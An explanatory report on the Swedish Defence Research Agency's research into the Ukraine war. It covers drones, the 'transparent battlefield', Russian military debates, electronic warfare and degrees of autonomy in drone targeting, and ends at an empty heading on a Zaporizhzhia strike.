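# The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) on AI, drones and autonomy in the war in Ukraine

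## FOI and its work on the war in Ukraine

The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) is the Swedish state's research institute for military and security questions. The abbreviation comes from its Swedish name, Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut, or "the research institute of total defence", where "total defence" means military and civil defence together. Its staff include engineers who work on sensors, weapons and radio equipment, and analysts who study Russia's armed forces, economy and politics. Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both groups have studied the war to learn about Russia and about how drones, jamming and self-steering weapons are changing the way armies fight. Sweden uses the results in training, trials and planning.

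### A research agency with clients

FOI is an agency under the Ministry of Defence, and the government wrote its first instruction in November 2000. *Förordning med instruktion för Totalförsvarets forskningsinstitut* (2000) tasked the agency with research, developing methods and technology, and inquiries for total defence. It also required relevance, integrity and scientific quality. The current instruction, published in the official statute book, Svensk författningssamling (2024), took effect on 1 January 2025. It gives the agency a board of up to nine members and a director-general as its head, and allows FOI to charge fees for its work.

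FOI describes most of its activities as assignments in Academic Positions' *FOI, Swedish Defence Research Agency*, a profile for job seekers. Its largest clients are the Swedish Armed Forces, the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration and the Government Offices (the ministries). Civilian agencies also order studies. For example, two FOI researchers examined art in wartime Ukraine for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which published *The war in Ukraine*.

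The question in an FOI report often comes from someone who has a decision to make. This helps keep the work relevant but puts some strain on its independence, because clients choose what to ask even though they aren't supposed to influence the answer. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Sweden’s Military Aid Proves Effective in Ukraine* recounts that the government ordered an evaluation of Sweden's arms donations in January 2026. In that case, the government was asking one of its own agencies about its own policy.

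Other Swedish bodies work on the same war, and outsiders easily confuse them with FOI. The Military Intelligence and Security Service (MUST) is part of the Armed Forces and assesses threats to Sweden. In its annual report for 2025, MUST names Russia as the "dimensioning" military threat, the one against which Sweden measures its defence. But from the start, FOI was also to do defence intelligence work, under a separate ordinance mentioned in its instruction of 2000.

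The Defence Materiel Administration (FMV) buys equipment for the Armed Forces and runs many of the projects in which FOI takes part. In August 2025 ministers told FMV to set up cooperation with Ukraine on defence innovation. The Government of Sweden's *Uppdrag att etablera en samverkansstruktur inom försvarsinnovationsområdet med Ukraina* (2025) names FOI among the partners, and FOI's role is to supply knowledge. A year later the Armed Forces were told to set up a similar function at home to shorten the time between identifying a need and getting equipment to combat units. FOI is to contribute its expertise to this as well, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *The Swedish Armed Forces are tasked with building a defence innovation function*.

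The Swedish Defence University educates officers and does academic research. Its subjects range well beyond what a military client would commission. For example, its *Theme: The war in Ukraine* includes work on children's health and on soldiers who fall in love with other soldiers at the front.

Sweden is now helping Ukraine in a similar way. An August fact sheet (Government of Sweden, 2025) lists support for a defence research institute with FOI, a materiel administration with FMV and an education programme with the Defence University.

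### Basic terms

An unmanned system is a vehicle in the air, on land or at sea with no person aboard, steered by a remote operator or by its own software. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that the drones Russian forces used to strike Kyiv on 2 December 2026 had an autonomous guidance system.

FOI has trained instructors for Interflex, a UK-led programme in Britain in which Ukrainian soldiers learn about first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through a live video link, often straight into a target. More than 100 people from the Swedish Army and Home Guard took part in a summer course with theory, demonstrations and hands-on practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI trains instructors for Ukraine*. FPV drones were a main subject, and FOI planned to follow up with advice on which FPV systems to buy for the training.

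Unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) are the land counterpart of aerial drones. One Ukrainian unit used them for the supply runs and evacuations that had exposed soldiers to extreme risk. One winter, drones hit the vehicles so reliably that the unit sharply reduced their use. In Nordic Defence Sector's *You can’t hide from drones*, an officer named Oleksandr put the risk of losing one at "one hundred percent".

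A glide bomb is an aircraft bomb with wings and a guidance kit. The wings let the pilot release it far from the target, out of reach of many air defence weapons. Russia planned to make more than 70,000 glide bombs in 2025, according to the trade news site Nordic Defence Sector. The site lists them among Russia's remotely controlled systems, but that label is imprecise because a typical glide bomb uses satellite navigation to reach a fixed point, and nobody pilots it after release.

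Electronic warfare means using radio energy to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's communications, navigation and sensors, and protecting one's own. Jamming satellite signals can throw a drone off course, which is one reason Russia has developed drones and cruise missiles that, as Kryzhanivska notes, can navigate without such signals. The Swedish RBS 70, a short-range air defence missile used by Ukraine, has no radio link to jam because its operator guides it along a laser beam. The Swedish Armed Forces report that it resists electronic interference well.

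### FOI's Ukraine work since 2022

FOI's researchers have published under the agency's own name and in outside journals. The main items, together with one government assignment on electronic warfare, are these:

- May 2022: Dalsjö, Jonsson and Norberg (2022), in *A Brutal Examination*, describe Russia's early failures in the war, among them broken-down logistics, low morale, terrible communications and muddled command.
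- April 2023: Ekman and Nilsson (2023), in *Ukraine’s Information Front*, use interviews to explain Ukraine's success in wartime communication, which they trace to society as a whole more than to central planning.
- May 2023: Wavell Room (2023), a British military website, cites a forthcoming FOI memo in which Russia begins the air war with more than 300 combat aircraft in the region against Ukraine's 80 or so.
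- June 2023: Engqvist, Wannheden and colleagues (2023), in *Russia's War Against Ukraine and the West*, eleven authors in all, assess the first year of war and expect a long Russian confrontation with the West however the fighting goes.
- 2023: Dalsjö (2023), in *Kriget i Ukraina och den euroatlantiska säkerhetsordningen*, argues that the war is a violent break that will change the European security order.
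- 2025: FOI publishes a report on unmanned vehicles in ground combat.
- December 2025: Vendil Pallin and Pynnöniemi (2025), in *The Future Russian Way of War, Part 4*, cover Russia's hybrid tools, with FOI's Carolina Vendil Pallin writing on cyber warfare.
- March 2026: The government tells FOI, FMV and the Armed Forces to do more in an international electronic warfare coalition for Ukraine, which Sweden and Germany have led since June 2025, according to the Swedish Ministry of Defence's *Increased participation in capability coalition in support of Ukraine* (2026).
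- 2026: FOI publishes a report on how the war has changed Russian military thinking.
- November 2026: FOI presents its evaluation of the major weapon systems that Sweden gave Ukraine in 2022–2024.

The early work is mostly about Russia as a state and an army. Drones become a subject of their own later in the list.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of FOI's published work on the war relies on open sources such as news, official statements, social media and other institutes' studies. This is a problem because everyone who produces such material during a war has a stake in it. About ten weeks after the invasion, Dalsjö and colleagues published an article they called a first assessment, written from biased sources about an army that was still adapting. They warned against replacing an overestimate of Russia with an equally gross underestimate.

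Estimates of Russian losses remained imprecise after a year of war. FOI's news text on the 2023 anthology, carried by Eurasia Review as *Russia’s Confrontation With The West To Be Protracted*, puts first-year losses at between 50,000 and 100,000 killed or wounded. The wide range is an honest reflection of the uncertainty, which also affects any analysis based on these figures, such as an estimate of how soon the Russian army could recover.

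Interviews bring researchers closer to events. Ekman and Nilsson prepared for two months, booked meetings across Ukrainian government, media and civil society, and travelled to Kyiv in the autumn of 2022. Shortly after they arrived, Russia began its bombing campaign against civilian targets, and they had to leave and do the remaining interviews remotely.

The people Ekman and Nilsson spoke to were also professional persuaders describing their own success. Ekman and Nilsson recognise the risk, writing that strong narratives shape how people, including researchers, understand a war. They also found that the Ukrainian state had gained a fairly high degree of control over the information circulating inside the country, especially in broadcasting, through censorship and centralisation. The Ukrainian military balances what it shares against what it withholds. This may be sensible in a war for survival,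 but it means that foreign analysts who rely on Ukrainian information see only a selection.

Official figures carry a different risk because many of them are plans that readers can mistake for measurements. The 70,000 glide bombs were a production target, and the 15,000 UGVs, also from Nordic Defence Sector's summary of FOI's ground combat report, were the number Ukraine meant to acquire in 2025. Such plans can fail for lack of money, parts or workers, and vehicles that are built may sit in a depot or last only one trip.

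The KSE Institute (2025), a research centre in Kyiv, estimated that Ukrainian industry could make 10 million drones a year, though actual output may have differed. It also reported that drones engaged 80–85% of frontline targets by 2025, meaning that drones attacked them, whether or not the attacks succeeded. Such figures are still useful if read carefully. For example, a planned purchase of 15,000 UGVs is good evidence of what Ukraine's leaders wanted, though only weak evidence of what its brigades had.

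Russian military writing is a richer source than outsiders might expect, because Russian officers and theorists argue in print about what has gone wrong and what to build next. FOI's Russia specialists read these texts in Russian. The 2026 report on Russian military thinking draws on such a debate, and Jonas Kjellén, a contributor to the 2023 anthology, has written a study of Russian electronic warfare. However, the texts don't always show what the military is doing in practice. An officer who calls for lighter units may be describing a reform under way or complaining about the lack of one. Wartime censorship also limits what officers can admit about failure. The texts are most useful for identifying which problems the Russian military takes seriously.

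FOI's engineers make their own measurements in technical trials. The main Swedish effort is Demo Ucav, a demonstration project on uncrewed systems and defence against them, in which FOI works with FMV, the Armed Forces, universities, foreign partners and companies. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Trials underway in Sweden for joint UAS/C-UAS military project*, the partners want a test platform for quick experiments. Sweden is also setting up a test site at Karlsborg, in the south of the country, where FMV staff have trained on a reconnaissance drone called Stork, which can fly for four hours and find targets for an attack drone called Mace. In Defence Industry Europe's *Sweden establishes drone testing hub in Karlsborg to boost defence*, the operator Tommy Lindbäck says he found steering fairly easy but the attack hard, because the margins are small and crosswinds push the drone around.

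A trial can establish this kind of fact, which production figures can't. But crews at a Swedish test site aren't under attack, and the testers have to guess at the enemy's jamming. The results also go out of date quickly, since a new design in Ukraine can, as FOI found, go from drawing to use within weeks. FOI also runs tactical wargames to study how autonomous systems affect military command, a question no test range can answer. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI Evaluates Autonomous Systems in Wargames* describes this work. A wargame's results depend on its rules, and somebody has to decide in advance how well the drones work.

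Most people learn about these studies second-hand, which introduces errors. Nordic Defence Sector's article on the ground combat report draws on FOI's press release, so figures are relayed several times before they reach readers, and caveats are lost along the way. Similarly, when MUST warned of a growing Russian threat over the coming year, it meant possible strikes on individual military facilities or units, but Militarnyi's headline was *Russia May Start New War Within a Year*.

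Policy Commons' *Swedish Defence Research Agency* describes FOI's services as ranging from early concept studies to "real-time support during operations". Little of that operational support is likely to become public. Secrecy probably hides most on the subjects where detail matters most, such as which frequencies a jammer covers or how a particular Swedish radio performs against it. It also affects the public reports, where a reader can't always tell whether a cautious sentence reflects thin evidence or something the author knew and had to leave out.

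## How drones changed ground combat and how Russia is responding

The transparent battlefield is a central idea in both FOI's 2025 report on ground combat and its 2026 report on Russian military thinking. It refers to a front that drones and satellites watch so closely that troops can rarely gather or move unseen. Many Russian and Western analysts use the idea to explain why the front line in Ukraine has moved so little since the autumn of 2023.

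### From constant surveillance to a stalled front

The explanation runs in five steps:

1. Drones and satellites detect any large gathering of troops or vehicles.
2. Artillery, glide bombs and attack drones hit whatever the sensors have found.
3. To survive, both armies spread out into small groups.
4. Small groups can seize a trench or a village, but they can't break through a defended line and keep going.
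5. The war becomes positional. Front lines barely move, and each side tries to wear the other down.

Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the Russian General Staff, writes that any concentration of units "becomes an immediate target" and that a bigger one attracts more fire. The passage appears in *Strategic positional deadlock* (2026), published by the Stockholm Centre for Eastern European Studies (SCEEUS). Drones also make older weapons more dangerous, because an ordinary gun becomes about as efficient as a precision weapon when a drone crew corrects its aim. Satellite links let gunners spread out their guns instead of lining them up in a battery.

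Estimates of the damage done by drones are high. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study by Molloy, credits small drones with 60–70% of Russian equipment losses, about 80% of battlefield casualties and 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. OSW (2025), a think tank in Warsaw, credits drones with nearly 85% of the targets destroyed at the front. The KSE Institute gives a similar figure, but for targets attacked rather than destroyed. Molloy nevertheless calls the idea that drones can do everything "simply wrong" in *World-first report reveals the realities of drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026), a news item on her research from her university, UNSW.

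According to SCEEUS, soldiers now attack in small groups on foot, or race across open ground on motorbikes, quad bikes and buggies. In some places six to eight Ukrainian soldiers hold a kilometre of front, where Russian regulations would call for a company of 100. Brigades and divisions have to keep their main warehouses and repair shops more than 100 kilometres back, and a unit that far from its supplies can't advance far even if it finds a gap. Russian troops advanced at most 50 kilometres in 2025, a slower rate than in the First World War. Dispersal also cancelled much of Russia's advantage in numbers, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication.

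### Limits on what the sensors detect

According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary of the 2025 report, FOI says that battlefield transparency (how much an army can see) varies with weather, light and electronic warfare, and considers it increasingly important to adapt to these conditions.

FTF Sweden (2024) described Russian units that attacked before dawn and moved troops and supplies at night, and a Ukrainian plan to respond by fitting drones with night-vision and infrared cameras. Darkness therefore offers cover only until the other side has enough of these cameras. The same publication reported that small drones lasted a few days on average and that Ukraine was losing 10,000 a month. An army that wants to keep the battlefield transparent therefore has to keep buying replacements.

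Jamming can also blind drones, but Molloy found that there weren't enough jammers along the front to cover all the frequencies drones use, which left persistent gaps. Analisi Difesa's *La guerra sotto gli occhi dei droni* ("The war under the eyes of drones", November 2026) describes Russia as still changing its tactics, camouflage and protection. The continued work on camouflage suggests that hiding from drones is still possible.

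So the claim about detection holds best for large formations. Small groups can still get through undetected, at least sometimes, and Russian infiltration tactics depend on this.

SCEEUS offers a simpler explanation than dispersal for why forces can't break through: neither side has enough troops in reserve. It argues that military theorists have paid too little attention to this problem. When Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in the summer of 2024, Russia needed 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers to push the Ukrainians out but managed to send no more than 5,000 in the first weeks. Russia was short of soldiers it could move, even on its own territory and with its prestige at stake, and sensors don't explain that shortage.

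If SCEEUS is right, an army with large reserves might be able to absorb the losses and push through anyway. One Russian journal article describes a scenario in which three or four armies do this and reach Ukraine's western border within days. Nobody has tried it against the current density of drones, so the two causes are hard to separate. The Swedish Defence University's *The war in Ukraine and the future of warfare* (2026), which presents a new book on the subject, likewise warns against explaining the war by any single technology.

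Events in 2026 have also cast doubt on the idea that transparency must end in stalemate. In *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and a New Phase of the War*, Barros and Stepanenko (2026) argue that the fighting is moving from positional stalemate to a phase of tactical manoeuvre. Ukraine has been attacking the Russian system of sensors and weapons with strikes well behind the front, and has resumed armoured manoeuvre on a limited scale. In April 2026 Russia lost more ground than it took, for the first time in any month since the summer of 2023. The net loss was small, at 116 square kilometres, and the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, where both analysts work, says the shift favours Ukraine "at least for now".

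Drones had helped attackers before that. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) reports that Russian crews were striking targets in the near rear, making it easier for Russian troops to advance on key towns. Both cases fit the original argument if it is narrowed to say that the front freezes when both sides can see and strike. An army that blinds its opponent or cuts off its opponent's supplies may be able to move again.

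### FOI's findings on ground combat

FOI's 2025 report examines what these changes mean for soldiers. According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary, it found that technically limited systems have worked very well where soldiers adapted their methods to what the machines could do. For example, a Ukrainian interviewee told Molloy that an off-the-shelf Mavic, a Chinese camera drone, could fly about three kilometres, but with new antennas and signal boosters his unit could send it 15 kilometres out and bring it back, given some luck and no jamming. Russian crews use a fixed-wing drone called Molniya to carry a smaller FPV drone towards its target. The FPV drone then flies on by itself.

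FOI lists four jobs for aerial drones: reconnaissance, target acquisition (locating a target precisely enough to hit it), attack and damage assessment. Together these cover a strike from start to finish. A crew that can watch the result knows at once whether to send another drone, so it matters less if each drone is crude.

Molloy, like FOI, measures the pace of innovation in weeks, but that pace has limits. *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, a November 2026 commentary by Robert Tollast for the British defence institute RUSI, describes how Russia's small jet-powered missiles outpaced the cheap interceptor drones that Ukraine had built to stop slower ones. Tollast argues that how fast a country can innovate ultimately depends on engineering skills it has built up over years. FOI's timescale of weeks probably applies best to changes in antennas, software or airframes,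 where the parts already exist.

Supply and medical care have become high-risk tasks. Baluyevsky attributes this to a modern army's dependence on a huge fleet of supply vehicles that are easy to find and destroy. Russian planners now want an assault group to include its own people to carry ammunition and evacuate the wounded, alongside drone operators and a team to defend against drones. FOI notes that Ukraine is trying to give the most dangerous jobs to remotely controlled vehicles.

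### Planned production and actual output

Daily rates give a sense of the scale of the two plans in the FOI report, Russia's for glide bombs and Ukraine's for UGVs. Here they are beside some later or related figures, with the rates calculated from yearly or monthly totals:

| Item | Figure | What it measures | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian glide bombs, 2025 | over 70,000 | planned production | about 190 |
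| Ukrainian UGVs, 2025 | 15,000 | planned acquisition | about 41 |
| Ukrainian UGVs, 2026 | at least 50,000 | claimed production | about 137 |
| Ukrainian FPV drones, 2025 | 4.5 million | estimated production | about 12,300 |
| Ukrainian drones, 2025 | over 200,000 a month | average use at the front | about 6,600 |

Reliable public counts of the glide bombs Russia built in 2025, or of the UGVs Ukraine received, are hard to find. The best clue about UGVs is indirect. *Morale* (2026), an article on the American military news site StrategyPage, puts Ukraine's 2026 production of ground combat drones at 50,000 or more. If that's true, the 2025 plan was well within reach. But the article describes vehicles armed with machine guns, while most accounts describe UGVs mainly hauling supplies, so it isn't clear which vehicles the number includes.

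The FPV figures come from Molloy, who counts seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones in 2022 and more than 500 companies in 2025. There were about 300 new FPV drones for every unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) Ukraine planned to acquire that year, which helps explain why FOI found that UGVs had played only a limited role so far, though their use was growing. FPV production also far exceeded use. Some drones were presumably in storage, in transit or faulty, and the two estimates may not cover the same types.

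### Russia's argument over mass

FOI's 2026 report is about how Russian officers and theorists understand the deadlock. According to Nordic Defence Sector's summary, FOI describes a "positional stalemate" in which ground forces have been unable to wage manoeuvre warfare. Traditionalists in the Russian army want to keep the focus on mass and firepower, while their opponents want to reorganise the army into smaller and lighter units. FOI also finds that the Russian navy still aims to be a global force, and that Russians are discussing how to restore the West's fear of nuclear weapons.

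The traditionalists' main problem is equipment. In official figures collected by SCEEUS, Russia's defence minister reported 1,535 tanks "produced and modernised" in 2023, and his successor expected about the same for 2024. But the number of old tanks in storage fell from as many as 4,000 to about 2,900 during 2024, so most of that year's output was probably repaired old tanks. Russia lost at least 1,400 tanks in the same year. People are easier to find than equipment, and Russia's ground forces grew from 280,000 in 2022 to 550,000 in 2025. But enlarging the armed forces by a third would require at least 50,000 more officers, and Russia's military schools have been producing about 14,000 lieutenants a year.

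Those who favour light units have a different problem, which is how to follow up a successful raid. Colonel General Trushin, a deputy chief of the General Staff, describes a "phased offensive" meant to solve this. Several small detachments probe a wide stretch of front to find the weakest point. Artillery and other weapons hit that point, one detachment attacks at once, and the others shift towards the gap so that the main forces can break through. But the main forces still have to gather somewhere, which again exposes them to surveillance. Trushin admits that breaking through remains a "topical problem".

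In practice Russia has done some of both, building a larger army that fights in smaller units. The general in charge of training says it has moved mainly to squads, platoons and companies. The War on the Rocks analysis predicts that Russia will keep a bigger force that depends on mobilisation. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* compares the Zapad 2025 exercise, which officially involved about 13,000 people, with Zapad 2021, for which Russia claimed nearly 200,000. The newer exercise was also more modular. Russia may have been rehearsing small-unit warfare on purpose, or it may have had few troops to spare.

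### A new branch for unmanned systems

FOI sees the new branch for unmanned systems as part of Russia's effort to restore manoeuvre through technology. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service reports in *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, published in February 2026, that Vladimir Putin ordered the branch's creation in autumn 2025. The service sees a more administrative purpose and is almost certain that Russia wants to centralise control, absorb the many improvised drone units formed during the war and teach them all the same methods.

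The reform should produce around 190 battalions, most of them flying aerial drones in the Ground Forces, Airborne Forces and Naval Infantry. Plans for UGV units are less developed. The navy is setting up attack units with unmanned boats in every fleet, and a related national project aims to train a million drone specialists by 2030. The Estonians expect the pace of these plans to depend on how long the war lasts and how it ends.

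According to OSW, Ukraine formed drone assault companies in early 2023 and an independent drone branch in June 2024, more than a year before Russia did. Russia may find it harder to get skilled people than drones. Rubikon, its best-known drone formation, began as an elite unit of innovators and professionals. The Institute for the Study of War suggests that Russia's recent attempts to recruit university students could mean it lacks the people to replicate Rubikon along the whole front.

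### How much has Russian thinking changed?

The studies disagree on this question. Oscar Jonsson's *A new face of war* (2026), a NATO Defense College paper funded by a US European Command programme, finds a strong renewed appreciation for positional warfare and attrition among Russian strategists. Before the war, Russia's strategy of "active defence" was meant to replace positional defence with manoeuvre. The strategists now believe that drones and space-based sensors have undermined surprise and the concentration of forces, both of which manoeuvre needs.

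Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez came to nearly the opposite conclusion in an August 2025 study for CNA, an American research organisation. They worked mainly from Russian military journals and found that strategic and operational thinking was largely the same as before the war, and that the military elite had "not embraced attritional warfare". Russian writers mostly insist that their concepts were right and blame poor planning, bad execution and unexpected Western aid. They admit that the ground forces couldn't manoeuvre, but tend to blame the transparent battlefield, which the CNA researchers treat almost as an excuse. The researchers call the overall attitude a mixture of "confirmation bias and technological fetishism".

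FOI calls the conflict a "transitional war", which falls somewhere between the two. It means that the war has exposed structural weaknesses but has also forced the Russian military to adapt and rethink. The term does not specify what the transition leads to.

All three studies find that Russia wants to restore manoeuvre and hopes technology will make this possible. Jonsson stresses AI, drones and a more networked military that can strike deep behind the front. CNA adds that Russian writers want a larger force. The network may be patchier than Jonsson's summary implies, since CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) finds that Russia no longer prioritises building one comprehensive automated command system.

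The researchers disagree partly because they are describing different people's views. *Russian Views On The Future Of Manoeuvrist Approach* takes Putin's public comments as a sign that the political leadership has accepted attrition and means to squeeze Ukrainian forces out slowly. Meanwhile, military theorists can keep planning for a faster war. According to SCEEUS, most of them avoid the words "positional deadlock" because Putin and the defence ministry keep announcing success. It is therefore risky to infer from their journals that nobody in the Russian military doubts the old doctrine.

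The evidence of change is much stronger for organisation and tactics. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* describes armies and corps that have turned into static headquarters, each assigned to a fixed sector, which suits a positional war. Dara Massicot goes further in an October 2025 essay, covered in Euromaidan Press' *Russia adapts military strategy, posing new challenges for Ukraine and Western allies*, and calls the Russian military a learning organisation. The Estonian account supports her on the scale of the reform, which involves 190 new drone battalions. But the Estonians also expect the new units to strengthen existing Russian practices such as reconnaissance, artillery fire and precision strikes, so the reform may not change Russia's idea of how to win.

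Russia's neighbours would still have reason to worry if its doctrine stayed the same. Petersen and colleagues expect Russia to try to avoid another grinding war by striking fast and hard at the start. They think a Russian military much like that of 2025 could still achieve its aims in a limited operation, for instance in the Baltic region. The Estonians report that the Baltic Fleet has already formed a regiment of unmanned naval strike vehicles, and that the Leningrad Military District, which faces Estonia and Finland, has a drone regiment. Both were still receiving personnel and equipment in February 2026.

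## Electronic warfare and autonomous targeting

Most drone pilots in Ukraine control their drones by radio, so jamming the signal can stop many of the drones. FOI published a long study of Russia's jamming forces in September 2018, more than three years before the full-scale invasion.

### Russian electronic warfare before the invasion

*Russian Electronic Warfare* (Kjellén, 2018) covers the ten years after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. By the end of that period, Western experts widely agreed that Russia had advanced greatly in electronic warfare, because they had seen its new jammers used in eastern Ukraine and Syria. Kjellén concluded that they were essentially right about the growth but had concentrated on eye-catching offensive systems and paid too little attention to how Russia was protecting its own forces.

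Special units monitored the Russian military's own emissions so that a stray radio signal didn't give away a position, and they had begun to deal with soldiers' smartphones as well. Russia was also distributing satellite-navigation jammers more widely to make guided munitions less accurate.

In 2009 Russia created a separate arm, the Electronic Warfare Troops, with a headquarters in the General Staff. By 2016 it had formed five independent brigades, one for each of its four military districts and one directly under the General Staff. Electronic warfare companies also served inside combat formations. In autumn 2017 the brigade in Kursk received the first company specifically for fighting drones.

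Russian specialists saw jamming as a way to offset NATO's lead in drones, satellites and networked command. They also wanted jamming to play a larger role in air defence, because they considered missiles too slow and costly to use against drones. Much of this comes from an annual digest written by electronic warfare officers and manufacturers, and Kjellén warned against trusting their praise of their own units and products. He was also sceptical of reports that Russia had used microwave weapons to destroy drones in eastern Ukraine, because ordinary jamming could have brought them down.

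Kjellén expected electronic warfare to remain central to Russian military thinking, and the war has confirmed this. Euromaidan Press dates the deployment of jammers against drones to 2023 and Russia's first drones with fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't affect, to 2024. The cables also support his observation that reliance on electronics creates weaknesses as well as opportunities, since Russia had planned to jam a more advanced opponent's drones and then had to protect its own.

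Some of his other expectations are harder to judge from public evidence. He doubted that Russia could keep modernising at the same pace, because it had relied on reviving Soviet projects and would eventually run out of them. He also thought a shared command system, then in its early stages, would make large-scale jamming much more effective if it worked.

### Why jamming leads to autonomy

An FPV pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video. Many longer-range drones also use satellite signals to work out where they are. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting more strongly on the same frequencies.

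Distance usually helps the defender, because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's signal reaches it 10,000 times as strongly as the pilot's. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last seconds of an attack, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and buildings can cause the same problem without any jammer, because a diving drone may drop out of its pilot's line of sight.

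One response to jamming is to replace the radio link with a thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian developers were fitting fibre-optic cables to cheaper drones and had reportedly introduced fibre-optic drones that relay signals to others, extending their range to as much as 60 kilometres. But a drone has to carry its cable, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The cable can also snag or break, and the drone still needs a pilot.

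Crews can also switch to frequencies that the enemy isn't jamming. Molloy's finding that jammers left persistent gaps suggests this often works. The advantage may not last, because the enemy can find the new frequency and jam it too. Crews then need new radios and antennas again.

Software can let a drone finish its attack without a link to its pilot. The drone carries a camera and a small computer that recognises objects and steers towards them. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing AI drones forward in Ukraine") that pilots still flew the drones manually, but that neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, could steer the last stretch.

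This software needs a clear view, so fog, smoke and camouflage can defeat it. It may also fail in surroundings unlike those in its training images. Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes such software, says it can adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026). Even then, someone has to collect new data and update the drones. The most serious drawback is that nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost.

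### Degrees of autonomy

People use "autonomous" for very different machines. Three terms help to separate them:

- **Automation** is the broadest term and covers any task a machine does by itself, such as holding a drone at a set height or flying it to fixed coordinates.
- **Last-stage guidance** keeps a drone on a target that its operator has already chosen, even if the radio link is lost.
- **Autonomous targeting** means that software itself finds or selects the target, with or without a person approving the strike.

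FOI researcher Martin Hagström discussed automation and autonomy at a naval technology conference in February 2025. His slides, *On the challenges of research* (Hagström, 2025), distinguish control of the vehicle from "mission autonomy", in which engineers break a mission down into subtasks that a machine can do. A drone can therefore be highly autonomous in one respect and not at all in another; for example, it might navigate across a country unaided but leave a person to choose the target.

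Hagström also argues that the engineering of automation is generic, but its use depends heavily on context. In theory, trains should be the easiest vehicles to automate, because they move in one dimension, and aircraft the hardest, but rail has proved very difficult to automate safely and aircraft the least difficult. Similarly, targeting software that can pick out an armoured vehicle in an empty field may do badly in a town full of vans and ambulances.

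Suppose a pilot locks the software onto a truck and then loses the link to the drone. This is last-stage guidance, because a person chose that truck. But if the truck drives behind trees, the software might find a similar one and attack it instead. Software would then have selected the second truck, whatever the manufacturer called the system. The classification depends on what the drone does when it loses sight of its target, and a drone that gives up the attack stays closer to the pilot's decision. Even if the drone hits the right truck, the pilot's information may be out of date, for example if civilians have since come close.

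In a Swedish test in January 2026, reported that September, a small drone flying over a snowy range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. The drone was BAE Systems' ALMA, running Scaleout's software. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), people defined and started the mission, and a pilot stood by with a working link but never had to step in. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the software relied on a map drawn by a human.

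This was autonomous targeting, since nobody pointed out the vehicle to the drone. People still had some control through the map, but how much depends on what was in the area it covered. On a closed test range, almost anything the drone could find was there for the test. If a map of the same size covered a village, the software would have to make far more serious choices.

Weapons that find their own targets aren't new. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. But Harpy looks for radar emissions, and few civilian objects emit similar signals, while a drone with a camera has to interpret everything in its images.

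The Swedish test is good evidence that a small aircraft can carry out the whole sequence, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in war. The link stayed up throughout, and InternetUA notes that BAE Systems Bofors didn't mention the strike in its press release about the event. Scaleout has described trials at Karlskoga in which another aircraft did all its computing on board at −18 °C. Hagström's advice that researchers need experiments, "not only demonstrations", applies here.

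### FOI's 2025 forecast

According to Nordic Defence Sector, FOI forecast in its 2025 report on ground combat that Ukraine and Russia would start using drones with autonomous targeting on a larger scale in the autumn and winter of 2025. FOI also noted official statements that human operators would continue to decide on strikes.

Some later developments fit the timing well. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptor drones had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November on Shahed-type drones, which Russia uses for long-range attacks on Ukrainian cities. She also described systems that could identify enemy vehicles by themselves, and some that could single out soldiers.

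But the interceptors used AI for last-stage guidance, and dozens of strikes over several months are few in a war in which Ukraine uses thousands of drones a day. *Ukranian Drones*, an undated article, says that drones under full human control were far more common than semi-autonomous ones and caused most battlefield wounds. As late as August 2026, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reported that armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen.

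Whether FOI's forecast was right depends partly on what it meant by autonomous targeting. If the term included software that spots a vehicle and lets a pilot decide whether to strike, the forecast looks fairly good, though there are no reliable figures for how many drones had this ability. If it meant software that chooses what to hit, FOI expected it too early, since by Ukraine's account Russia began testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia only in May 2026.

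Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported in October that both Russia and Ukraine used AI-powered drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

The official statements about human operators matched the usual practice. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and human oversight "critical in engagement decisions". Alvaro's *‘We’re seeing evolution, not revolution’* reports that Molloy also found that drones still relied on operators and technical specialists. There were exceptions, however, and at least one appears to have killed civilians.

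### The Zaporizhzhia strike

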